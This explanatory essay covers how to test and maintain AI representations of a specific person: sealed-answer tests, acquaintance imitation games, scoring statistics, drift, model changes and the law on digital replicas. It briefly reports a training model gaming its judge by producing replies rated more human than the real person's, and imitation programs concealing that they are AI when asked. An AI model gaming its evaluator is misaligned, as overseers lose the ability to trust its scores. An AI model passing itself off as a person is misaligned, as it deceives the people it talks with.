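Using a weaker model doesn't help much, because it makes its own mistakes rather than the person's. GPT-3 was far less capable than Dennett, but its bad answers were bad in ways that his never were. It's probably better to record the person's limits directly: subjects she knows nothing about, sums she avoids, and worked examples in which she explains a choice that an expert would call wrong. No study has shown how well this makes a strong model reason within someone's limits. The survey evidence is discouraging, because representations kept near-perfect factual knowledge whatever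 their instructions.

Families may not always want the representation to reproduce the person's limits. The son may prefer correct advice about instalments to his mother's. The representation could answer as she would and then give the sum with interest in a visibly separate note, so that he doesn't get the impression that his mother understood finance.

### Sealed answers

A better test can borrow its parts from these studies. It needs a living person, some new problems and a few other people.

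1. The builder writes 30 problems that the mindfile doesn't answer, some practical, some moral and some open-ended. A few volunteers try them first, and the builder drops any on which everyone agrees.
2. The baker writes a paragraph on each, saying what she would do, why, and what would change her mind. She seals the answers before she sees anything the representation has written.
3. Four other people answer the same problems. They should resemble her, for example her sister and three bakers of her age, because a teenager's answers would be too easy to rule out.
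4. The representation answers, and so does the same model without the mindfile.
5. Someone rewrites all the answers in plain, neutral prose, so that nobody can match them by slang or rhythm.
6. Judges who don't know the baker read one program answer beside the five human ones and choose the human answer whose reasons are closest. They note separately whether the decision is the same.
7. Three months later the baker answers ten of the problems again without looking at her first answers.

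A judge who guesses among five human answers will pick hers 20 percent of the time, or six times in 30 on average. Luck alone would produce 11 or more about once in 40 tries, so a score of 11 is fair evidence that the representation reasons a little like her. The version without the mindfile will probably also beat six, because some of her answers are just sensible. Only the difference between the two versions' scores is due to her records, and with 30 problems a difference of two or three could be chance. Her repeated answers show how high a score is reasonable to expect, since judges should match her second answer to her first more often than they match the program's answer to it.

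The builder can check reasons more directly by changing one detail at a time. If the baker wrote that she would refuse the developer because of her promise to the neighbour, one follow-up question can raise the price and another can have the neighbour move away. Her answer should stay the same in the first case and may change in the second. A representation that refused for the wrong reason will tend to change its answer when the price rises and keep it when the neighbour moves away. The baker has to seal her answers to the follow-ups too, because she might keep the house even if the neighbour moves away.

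Testing new ideas takes a slightly different procedure. For a handful of open-ended problems, such as what to do with an empty shop, the builder asks the representation, the model without the mindfile and the sister for exactly three ideas each. The number is fixed beforehand because a few of a hundred ideas would resemble the baker's by luck. The baker reads all nine ideas for each problem in random order and marks the ones that could have been hers. If she claims ideas from the model without the mindfile as often as the representation's, she is responding to their quality. The judges can also compare each idea with her own sealed ideas, in case she claims too many.

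If the baker has died, the builder can look for letters in which she explains a decision, remove them and any replies from the mindfile, and give the representation the same problem. Her sister and the other bakers can still supply the competing answers. The result will be weaker because there will be fewer problems to test it on and she will have chosen which reasons to write down.

After scoring, the sealed answers belong in the mindfile because they are probably the best evidence of how she reasons that anyone will ever collect. The next test will then need new problems.

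## Testing with people who know the person

The sealed-answer test removes the baker's slang and rhythm, and its judges have never met her. Her son, who has known her all his life, will talk to the representation with the slang left in. An acquaintance test uses judges who know the person. They chat with both the person and an imitation, or read replies from both, and try to tell which is which.

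### Why strangers are weak judges

A stranger doesn't know the baker, so they can judge only whether a reply sounds like something a person would write, and people are poor even at that. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which 786 people worked on text-based tasks in groups of three, some of which included AI agents. Afterwards, participants judged AI teammates to be human in 358 cases (about 52 percent) and AI in 217, and were unsure in 110. They judged real people to be human roughly 56 percent of the time.

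Showing strangers some of the person's writing helps less than one might expect. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write replies that a larger model could not tell from a particular user's. Then 360 people recruited online read some of a user's earlier messages and tried to choose which of two new replies the user had written. They picked the model's reply 57 percent of the time in chats with an AI assistant and 50 percent of the time on Reddit. This must be partly because the judges were weak. In the chats, they picked the reply from a version of the model without the special training 49 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually identified the real reply at least as well as they did.

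Guo and colleagues compared how strangers and acquaintances judged the answers. The volunteer who had donated ten years of messages answered 60 questions, half of them small talk and half about opinions and preferences. Five systems, all built on the same small model (Qwen2.5-7B), answered the same questions. Twelve judges ranked the six answers to each question by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. Seven had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, though none was an immediate relative. The other five were strangers who were given a short profile of the volunteer's education, work and demographics.

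The strangers preferred one of the systems, an ordinary model with a searchable memory of the messages and no fine-tuning, to the volunteer's own answers. The margin was far too wide to be chance. The acquaintances most often put the volunteer's real answer first, and they ranked the systems without fine-tuning lowest. A builder who had tested only on strangers would have chosen one of the versions that acquaintances found least convincing. With one volunteer and twelve judges, the exact figures mean little, and the significance tests treat every ranking as independent even though the same few people made them all. But the order of preference changed so much that the difference between the two groups is probably real.

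The answers to one question show what the friends may have noticed. When asked to choose between big and small cities, the volunteer chose big cities. The system that the strangers liked so much leaned towards big cities, but added that it sometimes wanted the quiet of a small town. A stranger may find that balance thoughtful, but a friend can tell whether the volunteer talks like that.

### The Personal Imitation Game

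The Personal Imitation Game (Wellyanto and colleagues, November 2026) returns to Alan Turing's original design, in which a judge chats with two hidden players at once. All three people know each other. One hidden player, the target, chats normally while the other, the impersonator, pretends to be the target. Both appear in one chat room as X and Y. After at most ten minutes, the judge names the real target and rates their confidence from 0 to 100. In the games between humans, the judge and the target each earned $5 if the judge was right, and the impersonator earned $10 if the judge was wrong.

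Players had to discuss a set task, either getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, stopping a runaway train, or defusing a bomb in a museum. Anyone who asked personal questions unrelated to the task forfeited that round's prize. Without this rule, a judge could have asked, "What did I give you for your birthday last year?"

The team began with ten groups of three students who said they knew each other well. Each student played each role once. Judges identified the real target in only 17 of 30 rounds, and their average confidence was not much lower when they were wrong (72) than when they were right (86). Closeness had no clear effect. Judges in the closest group were wrong in all three rounds, and judges in the next two closest groups were right in all of theirs. The researchers suggest that knowing someone well helps the impersonator as well as the judge.

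The researchers then recruited ten pairs of the lead author's friends, all men who had known him for 2 to 13 years, and secretly included the system built on his message archive.

| Judge | Players the judge had to choose between | Judge's choice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three friends | A friend, and another friend imitating him or her | The real target in 17 of 30 rounds (57%) | 39–73% |
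| The author's friend | The system and another friend, both posing as the author | The system in 7 of 10 (70%) | 40–89% |
| The author | Two friends, one imitating the other | The real target in 5 of 10 (50%) | 24–76% |
| The author's friend | The author and the system | The author in 13 of 20 (65%) | 43–82% |

Every interval includes 50 percent, so none of these results differs reliably from guessing. The author took a turn as judge only to keep up the deception. The other two rounds with the system are suggestive, because his friends mistook it for him more often than they mistook another friend for him, though less often than they recognized him.

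In the games between humans, the judges in most groups explained their choices with four of the twelve cues the researchers distinguished: word choice, typing habits such as typos and emojis, how organised the person seemed, and how outgoing. Few mentioned reply speed or the person's values. When the system played against the author, five of the seven judges it fooled said they had relied on writing style, and four mentioned personality.

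Other friends caught it by the same cues, because it overdid the author's habits. Six also complained of repetition, and one said a message that answered everyone at once felt like "a big wrap-up paragraph". One had expected the real man to be more proactive. The system also brought up the Temple of Dendur, an Egyptian temple in a New York museum, for no apparent reason, and a confused friend had to look it up. Six of the 20 said, when asked at the end, that they had suspected a player might be an AI.

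The ban on personal questions is the game's biggest weakness as a test of a representation, because it removes the best evidence an acquaintance has. The judge learns only how people sound when they plan an elephant rescue. Someone using the representation, such as the baker's son, will ask personal questions about things like birthdays within minutes.

The game also had only one artificial target, and the author designed both the system and the test and chose the judges from among his friends. Before the system faced him, all the judges had read its messages in a round where it took his place, so some may have mistaken its manner for his. It may also have helped the system that the author had to answer two chats at once, while each copy of the system answered one. The system ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, and a current model might do better. The researchers never entered the same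 model without the archive, so nobody knows how much the ten years of messages contributed.

### How many rounds a verdict needs

Brunet's distinguishing advantage, $|2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1|$, turns such counts into a single number, from 0 for guessing to 1 for judges who can always tell. The author's friends were right in 13 of 20 rounds, an accuracy of 0.65, so their advantage was $|2 \times 0.65 - 1| = 0.30$. Judges who are usually wrong also score above 0. Wang and colleagues' strangers identified the real chat reply 43 percent of the time, which gives an advantage of 0.14. They perceived a difference but took it for a sign of the real person. The round in which the system competed with a friend has no advantage score, because the author was not in the room.

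Luck can look like skill in a short test because the advantage is just as large when most guesses are wrong as when most are right. Someone who flips a coin for 20 rounds usually won't get exactly ten right, and their average advantage over many such tests is about 0.18. An advantage of 0.30 from 20 rounds is therefore weak evidence that the friends could tell the difference.

It is equally weak evidence that they couldn't. Suppose friends really can pick out the author 65 percent of the time. The number of rounds $n$ that would reveal this depends on two choices: how often the test may raise a false alarm (5 percent, which gives the factor 1.96) and how often it should detect a real difference (80 percent, which gives 0.84). Then

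$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35}}{0.65 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 85$$

Wellyanto and colleagues had 20 rounds. With that many, judges have to be right at least 15 times before the result counts as different from chance, and judges with a true accuracy of 65 percent manage this only one time in four. A finding of "not distinguishable from chance" therefore reflects the size of the experiment at least as much as the quality of the imitation, and the researchers treat their rates only as suggestive.

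Showing that an imitation is indistinguishable takes far more testing. The tester must choose a margin, such as a true accuracy between 45 and 55 percent, and collect enough rounds to rule out anything outside it. By the usual formula, a perfect imitation would need about 860 rounds, or about 215 if the margin is 40 to 60 percent. None of the acquaintance tests described here included that many rounds with a single system.

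An average can also hide one very good judge. If seven people guess and the baker's son is right 90 percent of the time, the group's accuracy may be only 55 percent, but the program has failed with the person it was built for. Brunet therefore reports the typical judge's result separately from the best judge's.

### Three-minute chats with one partner

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, with imitations of 12 people and 114 participants who each knew one of them. In each three-minute chat, the participant's partner was either the person or a program imitating them. Half the set topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, needed little personal knowledge, and the other half, such as a favourite holiday, depended on it. Participants could ask whatever they liked. After each chat, they rated the partner from "definitely AI" to "definitely human" and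 were then told which it was.

| Chat partner | Taken for the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5.4% |
| o1, prompted | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 of the person's replies | 25.4% |
| The same, on 4,000 replies | 35.1% |
| The same, on all usable replies (13,000 on average), without a memory | 42.1% |
| The same, with a memory | 44.4% |
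| The real person | 70.5% |

Except where noted in the table, each program could search a memory of the person's message history. The memory had three levels, from single events to general patterns, so the program could start from a broad theme and look up the details.

Participants doubted the real person three times in ten, presumably because they expected to meet a machine, so a program should be measured against 70.5 percent rather than 100. If half of the chats are with the real person, the distinguishing advantage is the difference between the rates at which participants accepted the real person and the program as real, 0.705 − 0.444, or 0.26. Judges would then be right 63 percent of the time, close to the 65 percent in the Illinois game. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since the games were different and the Illinois figure could easily have been ten points higher or lower.

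How often participants texted the person and how much experience they had with AI predicted whether they would detect the programs, but emotional closeness did not. Siblings and good friends who rarely exchanged messages with the person were easy to fool. A supplier who texts a woman twice a week may therefore be a better judge of her typing than a son who phones her every Sunday.

Participants who asked about the present were best at identifying the programs. Questions about the recent Super Bowl halftime show or the partner's location and surroundings repeatedly exposed them. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't work, because the programs stayed in character, and neither did most of the trick prompts people had heard about. A program with the current date and web search could now answer some questions about the news, but it would still have no information about something like the baker's oven breaking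 that morning.

Most participants were computer science students in their early twenties. They may know more about AI than a typical family does, but they have had fewer years to get to know anyone.

### Fine-tuning against retrieval

Shi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works better than prompting, even when the fine-tuned model is much smaller. The prompted models sounded polished and far too enthusiastic. Guo and colleagues report that fine-tuning was better for small talk, while retrieval or memory was better for opinions and preferences.

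The two disagree less than this suggests. In the ranking test, acquaintances ranked the fine-tuned model above the one with retrieval alone 61 percent of the time. They ranked a model with both above fine-tuning alone 61 percent of the time and above retrieval alone 69 percent of the time. The program with both was also the most convincing in the three-minute chats, although its small lead over fine-tuning alone could be due to chance. Its memory raised the ratings on personal topics from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 7, but lowered them slightly on general topics because the program sometimes brought up a remembered detail where it didn't belong.

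Guo and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between style and detail with three models' answers to a question about favourite films. The fine-tuned model's answer was mysteries and science fiction, in the volunteer's style. The retrieval model's answer was mostly action and fantasy, and included *The Lord of the Rings*. The combined model's answer was mostly science fiction, and included *Interstellar*. The retrieval and combined models had access to the same messages but described different tastes, so a reply that includes a film title isn't necessarily better grounded.

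Another result seems to go against fine-tuning altogether. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) made representations of 710 people who had been recorded on video calls with strangers. They tested whether a first conversation between two representations predicted how much the two real people liked each other when they met. The correlation was 0.28. It fell to 0.13 when the representations were fine-tuned on the participants' speech. When the same model read the real conversation instead, the correlation was 0.32. The fine-tuned representations repeated whole sentences in 74 percent of conversations, compared with 6 percent for the ordinary ones.

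But this team trained one set of adjustments on everyone's words together, with only about 1,200 from each person, and nobody who knew the speakers judged the result. In the three-minute chats, the most successful fine-tuning used an average of 13,000 replies by the one person being imitated. This team's study is better evidence for the gap between manner and judgement, because after a conversation the ordinary representations correctly identified which of two people had liked the other more in only 53 or 54 percent of pairs.

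The best method for the baker depends on how much writing she left. If she left thousands of messages, fine-tuning on them and adding retrieval is the most promising combination, and the builder should check the output for repeated sentences. With a few dozen letters, retrieval alone is safer. The prompted systems that did worse than fine-tuning are old, but the newer models that Gupta and Ishihara tested in January 2026 were still poor at copying an ordinary person's style from examples.

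### The target person as judge

The baker can check things her friends can't, such as whether a reply matches what she thinks but never says. But people don't hear themselves as others do, and evidence from writing suggests they judge their own style leniently.

Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, had 81 people complete writing tasks where a personal voice matters, such as wedding vows or an apology. For some tasks they wrote alone, and for others they edited a language model's draft until it sounded like them. They rated both kinds of text as representing their style equally well. But software that compares writing styles placed the edited texts closer to the model's writing, and to other people's edited texts, than to the person's own writing.

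The software may be counting features that nobody cares about, and each person's own samples came from different tasks, which exaggerates the distance. The researchers also suggest that people overlook differences and accept a draft as close enough. If so, the baker could approve a representation that her sister would immediately reject.

Missing memories are much easier for her to notice. In *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), which tested chatbots cloned from their own users, one participant said a clone that didn't know about their experiences is "obviously not me". Judgements of a clone's character are less reliable. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) raises the possibility that users project their view of themselves onto a clone. A woman who wrongly thinks of herself as patient may accept a patient clone and rate an accurate one lower.

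Judging is also tiring, as Turchin found when he labelled his sideload's answers "me" or "not me". After reading a hundred replies, a judge tends to become careless or irritable, and her scores then reflect her mood. After weeks of correcting the model, she may also pick up its phrases or get used to them, and its score will rise although it hasn't improved.

The builder can measure most of this with only a spreadsheet, by mixing the person's real replies with the program's. To use invented numbers, suppose the baker marks 80 short replies in random order, 40 from the program and 40 from messages she wrote years ago. She says "not me" to 14 of the program's replies (35 percent) and 8 of her own (20 percent). The 15-point gap is the meaningful result. If she rejects more and more of her own replies during a session, she is tired, so four sessions of 20 are better than one of 80. If the gap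 shrinks over the months without any change to the program, she is probably getting used to it.

Her verdict is most useful on what a reply says, and her friends' on how it sounds.

### A protocol

The design below combines the strengths of these studies and repairs some of their weaknesses. Nobody has yet run it.

1. **Judges.** Eight people who know the baker in different ways: her son and sister, two old friends, two colleagues and two regular customers. The builder notes how often each one texts her. None of them should have helped to improve the program, because a system tuned to please certain judges can learn their blind spots. Wang and colleagues saw this in early training runs, when a model found replies that its judge rated as more human than the human's.
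2. **Players.** Each judge chats for ten minutes with two hidden players, and one of them is always the baker. The other is the representation, the same model with only a one-page description of her, or a person who knows her well and wins a prize for fooling the judge. The human impersonator shows how hard the task is, and the bare model shows what the mindfile adds. The baker plays one chat at a time, and software evens out the reply speeds.
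3. **Questions.** In half the rounds the players discuss a set topic and personal questions are out of bounds. In the other half the judge may ask anything, including what happened at the cousin's wedding. If judges do well only when they may ask anything, the program has her manner but lacks her memories. If they do well in both, its manner is already giving it away.
4. **Context.** Before each round the builder tells the program the date, the weather and what the baker has done that day. Otherwise a question about the rain will end the game without testing anything that matters to a family.
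5. **Sessions.** Four sessions over three months, each with five rounds per judge: three with the representation, one with the human impersonator and one with the bare model. The judges write down their choice, confidence and reasons after each round, and learn the answers only after the last session.
6. **Scoring.** The builder reports the distinguishing advantage for each kind of impersonator and each kind of question, for the whole group and for the best judge.

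This gives 96 rounds against the representation, enough to detect a true accuracy of 65 percent. Results from the same eight people are weak evidence about other judges, but these eight are the ones the family cares about. The test takes about 27 hours of the baker's time. A shorter test is still worthwhile if the family claims less for it. With 24 rounds, they can expect to detect only a poor imitation, one that judges identify about 80 percent of the time.

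The judges should know from the start that a program may be playing. The Illinois team disclosed this only afterwards, which is harder to justify when a son is judging an imitation of his mother. Brunet wants researchers to assess how people are affected by being asked, in effect, to doubt a loved one's continuity. A warning will make judges more suspicious, as it did in the three-minute chats, but in a game with two players they will be suspicious of both.

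If the baker has died, nobody can run the live game, but the ranking test still works. The builder removes some of her real messages from the mindfile, along with any replies that quote them, and has the program and the bare model answer the same incoming messages. The judges who then rank the answers must not have seen the originals, so her sister can judge letters sent to the son but not those she received herself.

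## Keeping the representation faithful over time

Every test so far covers only the weeks in which the builder ran it, but the baker's son may keep talking to the representation for another twenty years. In that time he will tell it things, his family will change, and the company behind the underlying model will probably replace the model many times.

### Freezing or learning

The builder can freeze the representation at a certain date or let it keep learning. Turchin's sideload is frozen. Turchin and Sitelew report that it treats 9 March 2024 as the current date and has no information about anything later.

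A frozen representation of the baker would become outdated in the same way. It would ask about a dog that died two years ago and talk to her fifteen-year-old granddaughter as if the girl were five. The builder can hide some of this by adding today's date and the family's news to the prompt for each conversation and saving nothing afterwards. But the representation would then react to every event as if it had just learned of it, so if the baker's husband died after the freeze, it would be shocked by his death in every conversation. Freezing does let the family check that the files are still the ones the baker approved.

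Kiriluk's model learns, but it kept planning to finish an article that had already come out because its mindfile still described the article as unfinished. A list of established facts that overrides the mindfile fixed this. Software updates the list after each conversation, checking the form of each new entry, comparing it with existing facts, filtering out rubbish and logging the change. Six people have trust ratings between 0.8 and 1.0, so their statements presumably count for more than a stranger's.

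But a list that overrides the mindfile does so even when the list is wrong. Suppose the baker's nephew is one of the trusted people and remarks that she always said he could have the flat above the shop. The claim makes sense and contradicts nothing in her records, so it would probably be accepted. A month later, the representation tells her sister about the promise. The nephew may sincerely remember it that way.

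New material can also accumulate surprisingly fast. If the technical description of Kiriluk's model is right, its memory of its own conversations reached 1.8 megabytes after 22 days, while the mindfile describing his life is 4.2 megabytes. At that pace, the memory would be larger than the mindfile about seven weeks after the start. Some of the conversations are with other programs, including a model of Leo Tolstoy.

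One remedy is to keep the mindfile read-only and sort what visitors tell the representation by what it is about.

| A visitor's remark | What the builder does with it |
|---|---|
| "Your granddaughter has started university" | Saves it in a dated news file, under the visitor's name |
| "You forgave your brother in the end" | Keeps it out until a record or a second relative supports it |
| "You promised me the flat" | Never saves it as her memory, and tells the family |

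Visitors could then update the representation's information about the world without changing the baker's memories or values. This is safer, but it also prevents many changes the living baker would have gone through. For example, she might have grown fonder of her brother after his illness, but no record would support that change.

Brunet describes another option, a delegate, which is a partial copy that does one task for a limited time, writes a short report and ends. A delegate of the baker could spend three weeks negotiating with the developer, learning as it went, and hand her a page on the outcome. Only that page would enter the main representation, which would lose most of what happened but protect the representation from drift. Brunet also sees a moral problem, because if a delegate really had something at stake during its task, ending it would matter morally. He wants researchers to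 take a position on the moral status of such agents before they create any.

### The range of answers she might have given

Suppose the representation learns for six months while the baker is alive. Brunet thinks that comparing its answers with the baker's at the end is the wrong test over long periods, because the two will have been shaped by different events. The baker might have broken a leg that winter, or read a book that changed her mind about the mayor, and her own answers would have been different if she hadn't.

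He borrows his alternative from weather forecasting. Nobody can forecast the weather for a particular afternoon next March, but the climate tells us what range of weather to expect. A good long-run copy, in his phrase, has the "same climate, different weather" as the person. He uses this strictly as an analogy and doesn't claim that people are chaotic systems. His definition is

$$\text{climate} = P(\text{response} \mid \text{history}, \text{context})$$

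This is the probability of each possible response, given the person's history and current situation. Including the history and situation matters because two people can behave alike on average but differently in every particular case.

Suppose half the people who ask the baker for a loan are relatives and half are acquaintances. She says yes to 80 percent of the relatives and 20 percent of the acquaintances. The builder runs each of three programs many times on similar requests and uses the fraction of times it answers yes as its probability $p$. Each time the real baker decides, each program gets a penalty of $(p - o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if she lent the money and 0 if she didn't. This penalty, called the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, which means a program gets the lowest expected penalty by giving the true probabilities.

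| Program | Yes to relatives | Yes to acquaintances | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Rigid | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Matches her range | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |

All three programs say yes to half of all requests, as the baker does, and only the penalty distinguishes them. The rigid program always gives her most likely answer, so it leaves out her exceptions. Current representations are probably too rigid in the same way, since those in the Stanford study varied their survey answers much less than the people did. Even the best program has a penalty of 0.16, because the baker is not fully predictable.

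How much her own answers vary also determines how much the program's answers may drift. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she changes 9 of 40 answers over six months. A program that changes 8 is changing at about her rate, one that changes 20 is becoming too different from her, and a frozen one changes none. The builder should also check which answers changed. If they are all about the nephew, he has probably been talking to the program a lot.

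One objection is that this standard excuses too much, since a family can explain any odd answer as something she might have come to think. While she is alive, the scoring rule addresses this objection because the program has to state its probabilities before she answers. After her death there are no new answers to score. Brunet concedes that nobody can observe the other lives a person might have led, so any estimate rests on a few repetitions and a model, whose assumptions researchers should report.

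Researchers could still test the method on living people. They could build a hundred representations from records that stop in 2016, give each one a list of what happened to its target person afterwards, and ask for probabilities about that person's opinions today. The list would have to leave out the person's reactions, and the underlying models would need to have no other information about the people. Of all the answers that the representations gave a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent should be right. Nobody seems to have tried this.

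### A copy that someone can reset

Brunet's most striking idea is that the power to undo what happens to a copy will, in time, make it behave unlike a person. The baker made one bad loan and was cautious for twenty years. If her representation makes a bad loan and the operator restores yesterday's backup, the loan leaves no mark on it and it has no reason to become careful. Brunet offers this as a conjecture that holds under four conditions:

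1. The program has information about whether someone can save, restore or duplicate it, and this affects what it does.
2. Events have lasting consequences for its goals, resources or commitments, and it takes these into account when it changes.
3. Judges talk to it over a long period and can probe for caution, commitment, wear and the weight of past promises.
4. Nobody can fake these signs cheaply and reliably without meeting the first two conditions.

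When all four hold, he expects resettable copies to become easier to detect, especially for people close to the original. Someone who never met the baker might also notice, because a speaker who risks nothing by making promises eventually sounds that way.

Brunet once presented this as a theorem but has withdrawn that claim. The strong version conflicted with his own method, which judges a copy only by its behaviour, because a backup that nobody uses and that the program has no information about can't affect what it does. He therefore proposes an experiment to separate the effect of a program's belief that it can be reset from the effect of the operator's actual ability to reset it. Half the programs would believe that someone can reset them and half would not, and in half of each group the operator would really undo the consequences. He predicts that caution and reluctance to break promises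 will depend on the program's beliefs and its record of commitments, whatever the operator is secretly able to do.

The fourth condition looks the weakest. Language models have trained on many accounts of people who lost money and became careful, so a line in the prompt saying that the baker is still paying off a cousin's debt might make the model convincingly cautious for as long as the line stays there. If this imitation holds up for months, the conjecture fails, and Brunet accepts that this would be a major finding. The first condition is also often unmet. Turchin normally doesn't tell his sideload what it is, and when he tried, it went badly.

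Brunet knows of no study long enough to test the conjecture, and the Turing tests he reviews last minutes. The closest evidence comes from long-term users of companion chatbots, who complain a lot about lapses in memory and continuity. Li and Lan's interviews with mourners in China did not measure when a copy stopped convincing them. Brunet wants tests that run from ten minutes to six months and include versions of the copy with parts disabled, one of which can't change. He would control the number of messages separately from the length of the test, because ten exchanges over six months can reveal that nothing ever happens to the copy, while ten thousand in a week are more likely to expose contradictions.

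An untested conjecture isn't a good reason for a family to give up backups. Kiriluk's builder has to correct errors every day, and a representation that has absorbed a false promise is worse than one that is a little too carefree.

### Which representations have survived

So far, interactive representations have tended to disappear before anyone could find out how they age. As of September 2024, most of the closed-source projects on Turchin and Sitelew's list were lost or likely to be lost. The training data of all six open-source projects were still online, but none of the six had a working app of its own, so what survived was the material for a representation. The comparison slightly favors the open-source projects because they are newer. The oldest dated from 2020, while the oldest closed-source project dated from 2010.

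The representations stopped working mostly for commercial or technical reasons. Replika turned to selling AI girlfriends and disconnected the Mazurenko bot, although someone has since built a second one, which exchanges messages with Kiriluk's model. Ray Kurzweil's model of his father ran on Google technology that Google discontinued. A model's rules can also change while it stays available. According to Turchin and Sitelew, Gemini began refusing personally identifiable information in autumn 2024, especially in Russian, which makes it hard to model a Russian from his diaries.

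Wellyanto and colleagues can't run their system again because Google has retired the model it used and the team destroyed the message archive. Destroying the archive protected almost 3,000 correspondents. A family that wants to keep a representation has to protect the person's correspondents in another way.

A representation on a commercial platform also depends on the owner's finances. Character.AI, where people create AI characters and chat with them, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale, arguing that the data included sensitive chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The judge made the company reveal that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind one bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition.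 The states had also set nine conditions for the treatment of user data, but Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the 48-page form of contract for bidders.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. User information moves with the platform so that people keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, except for accounts of users under 18. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to close the sale around the end of the month.

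If the baker's son had built a character of his mother there, a firm he had never heard of would soon own the service and everything he had told it. He would still be better off than if the service had shut down. A 16-year-old who had built a character of her grandmother would not find it on the new owner's platform.

### When the underlying model changes

Even if the mindfile is preserved, changing the model changes the representation. Turchin and Sitelew found that each model's responses had a distinct feel, which instructions such as a ban on bullet points for Gemini could only partly correct. The models' background knowledge also differed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned so much about Soviet and Russian life that it recognised Turchin's university professors, so he had less to explain. A model with less of that background would have filled the same gaps with different details.

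A stronger model does not necessarily represent a person more faithfully. Kiriluk's system stayed with Claude Sonnet because the larger Claude Opus destroyed the builder's voice when he tried it. The choice of model also mattered in Gupta and Ishihara's test of writing style, where Gemini 3 Pro did far better than the others. Opinions may survive a change of model better than manner does, since the Stanford team found little difference between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 on its survey beyond random variation.

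A model may also change while keeping the same name. Turchin thought that published models got worse over time and began merely listing facts, but he couldn't tell whether the company had altered something or he had grown used to the replies. Rerunning stored questions and comparing the new answers with the stored ones can help settle this. The builder should do so after every change to the model, the instructions or the fact list, and a few times a year regardless. Each question needs several runs because the same prompt can give different results.

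Suppose the old model matched 73 of the baker's 100 stored answers and the new one matches 66. Only the questions where one model matched the baker's answer and the other didn't can show which is better. If the new model lost 15 of the old one's matches and gained 8, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. If it had instead lost 18 and gained 5, for a score of 60, such a split would occur by chance about one time in a hundred, and the builder should keep the old model for as long as the company offers it.

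The builder could avoid forced changes by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. Turchin and Sitelew objected in 2024 that such models were expensive to run and weaker than the best commercial ones. The weakness matters less for imitating a person's manner, since the most convincing program in the three-minute chats with acquaintances was a small open model fine-tuned on one person's messages.

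Whatever the model, the family should store these things, in plain formats, in at least two places and with two people:

- the raw mindfile as it was on the day the baker approved it, including the recordings;
- the instructions, the software and the exact name and date of each model used;
- the test questions with her answers, both times she gave them, and the questions about events that never happened;
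- a few dozen replies that she or her sister accepted as right, for comparison with later ones;
- a log of every change, with who made it and why;
- the conversations, kept apart from the mindfile.

If the family can't preserve everything, it should prioritize the raw data and the person's own answers. A future builder can write better instructions for the model, but nobody can ask the person the questions again. The test questions and answers should also stay offline, because a later model trained on them would pass without resembling the person. Turchin published his personality file on GitHub, which is probably the best way to make it last, but most people's mindfiles contain too much about others to publish.

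### Who may change it or end it

Some recent laws give control over imitations of a person to that person or their heirs. Dolly Parton died on 25 August 2026, having said in 2023 that she would "have to decide how much of that high-tech stuff" she wanted. Tennessee's ELVIS Act treats a person's voice as property, so the decision now belongs to her estate, according to *The ELVIS Act, explained* (2026), a guide by the digital-afterlife company Afterlife AI. The right lasts at least ten years after death and continues for as long as the estate keeps using it. That gives an estate a reason to keep using a dead singer's voice whether or not she would have wanted it. Estates and relatives may also decide what the dead appear to say. *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) reports on a Harvard panel with Stacey Wales, whose family made an AI-generated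 courtroom statement depicting her late brother.

China has gone further in regulating the services themselves. Its rules on human-like AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must let users copy and delete their chat histories and must give notice before closing a service, in advance if possible. They may not offer virtual family members to minors, so a bereaved twelve-year-old could not use a commercial simulation of his mother. The data rights belong to the person who chats, so a son can copy his conversations, but the summary mentions no duty to give him a working copy of the representation.

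In September 2026 China's top court issued guidelines that bar making a recognisable digital replica of another person without consent. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) adds that a provider can be liable if it ignores a report of infringing content. A separate draft on digital humans would require providers to get specific consent before using sensitive personal data to model someone, and to delete personal data if that person withdraws consent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026). CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) notes that providers would also have to suspend or end a service and deregister the virtual human when they find a serious risk.

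Withdrawal is a strong protection, but only while the person is alive. None of these rules, as described, settles the disputes a family is likely to have, such as whether the son may make his mother's representation gentler or his aunt may have it switched off. The baker can decide much of this herself on the page where she gives permission. She could let her son add news but require her sister's agreement to any change in the fact list, and put someone with no stake in the house in charge of the tests. She could also set an end date, say ten years after her death, unless her son and sister both ask to continue.

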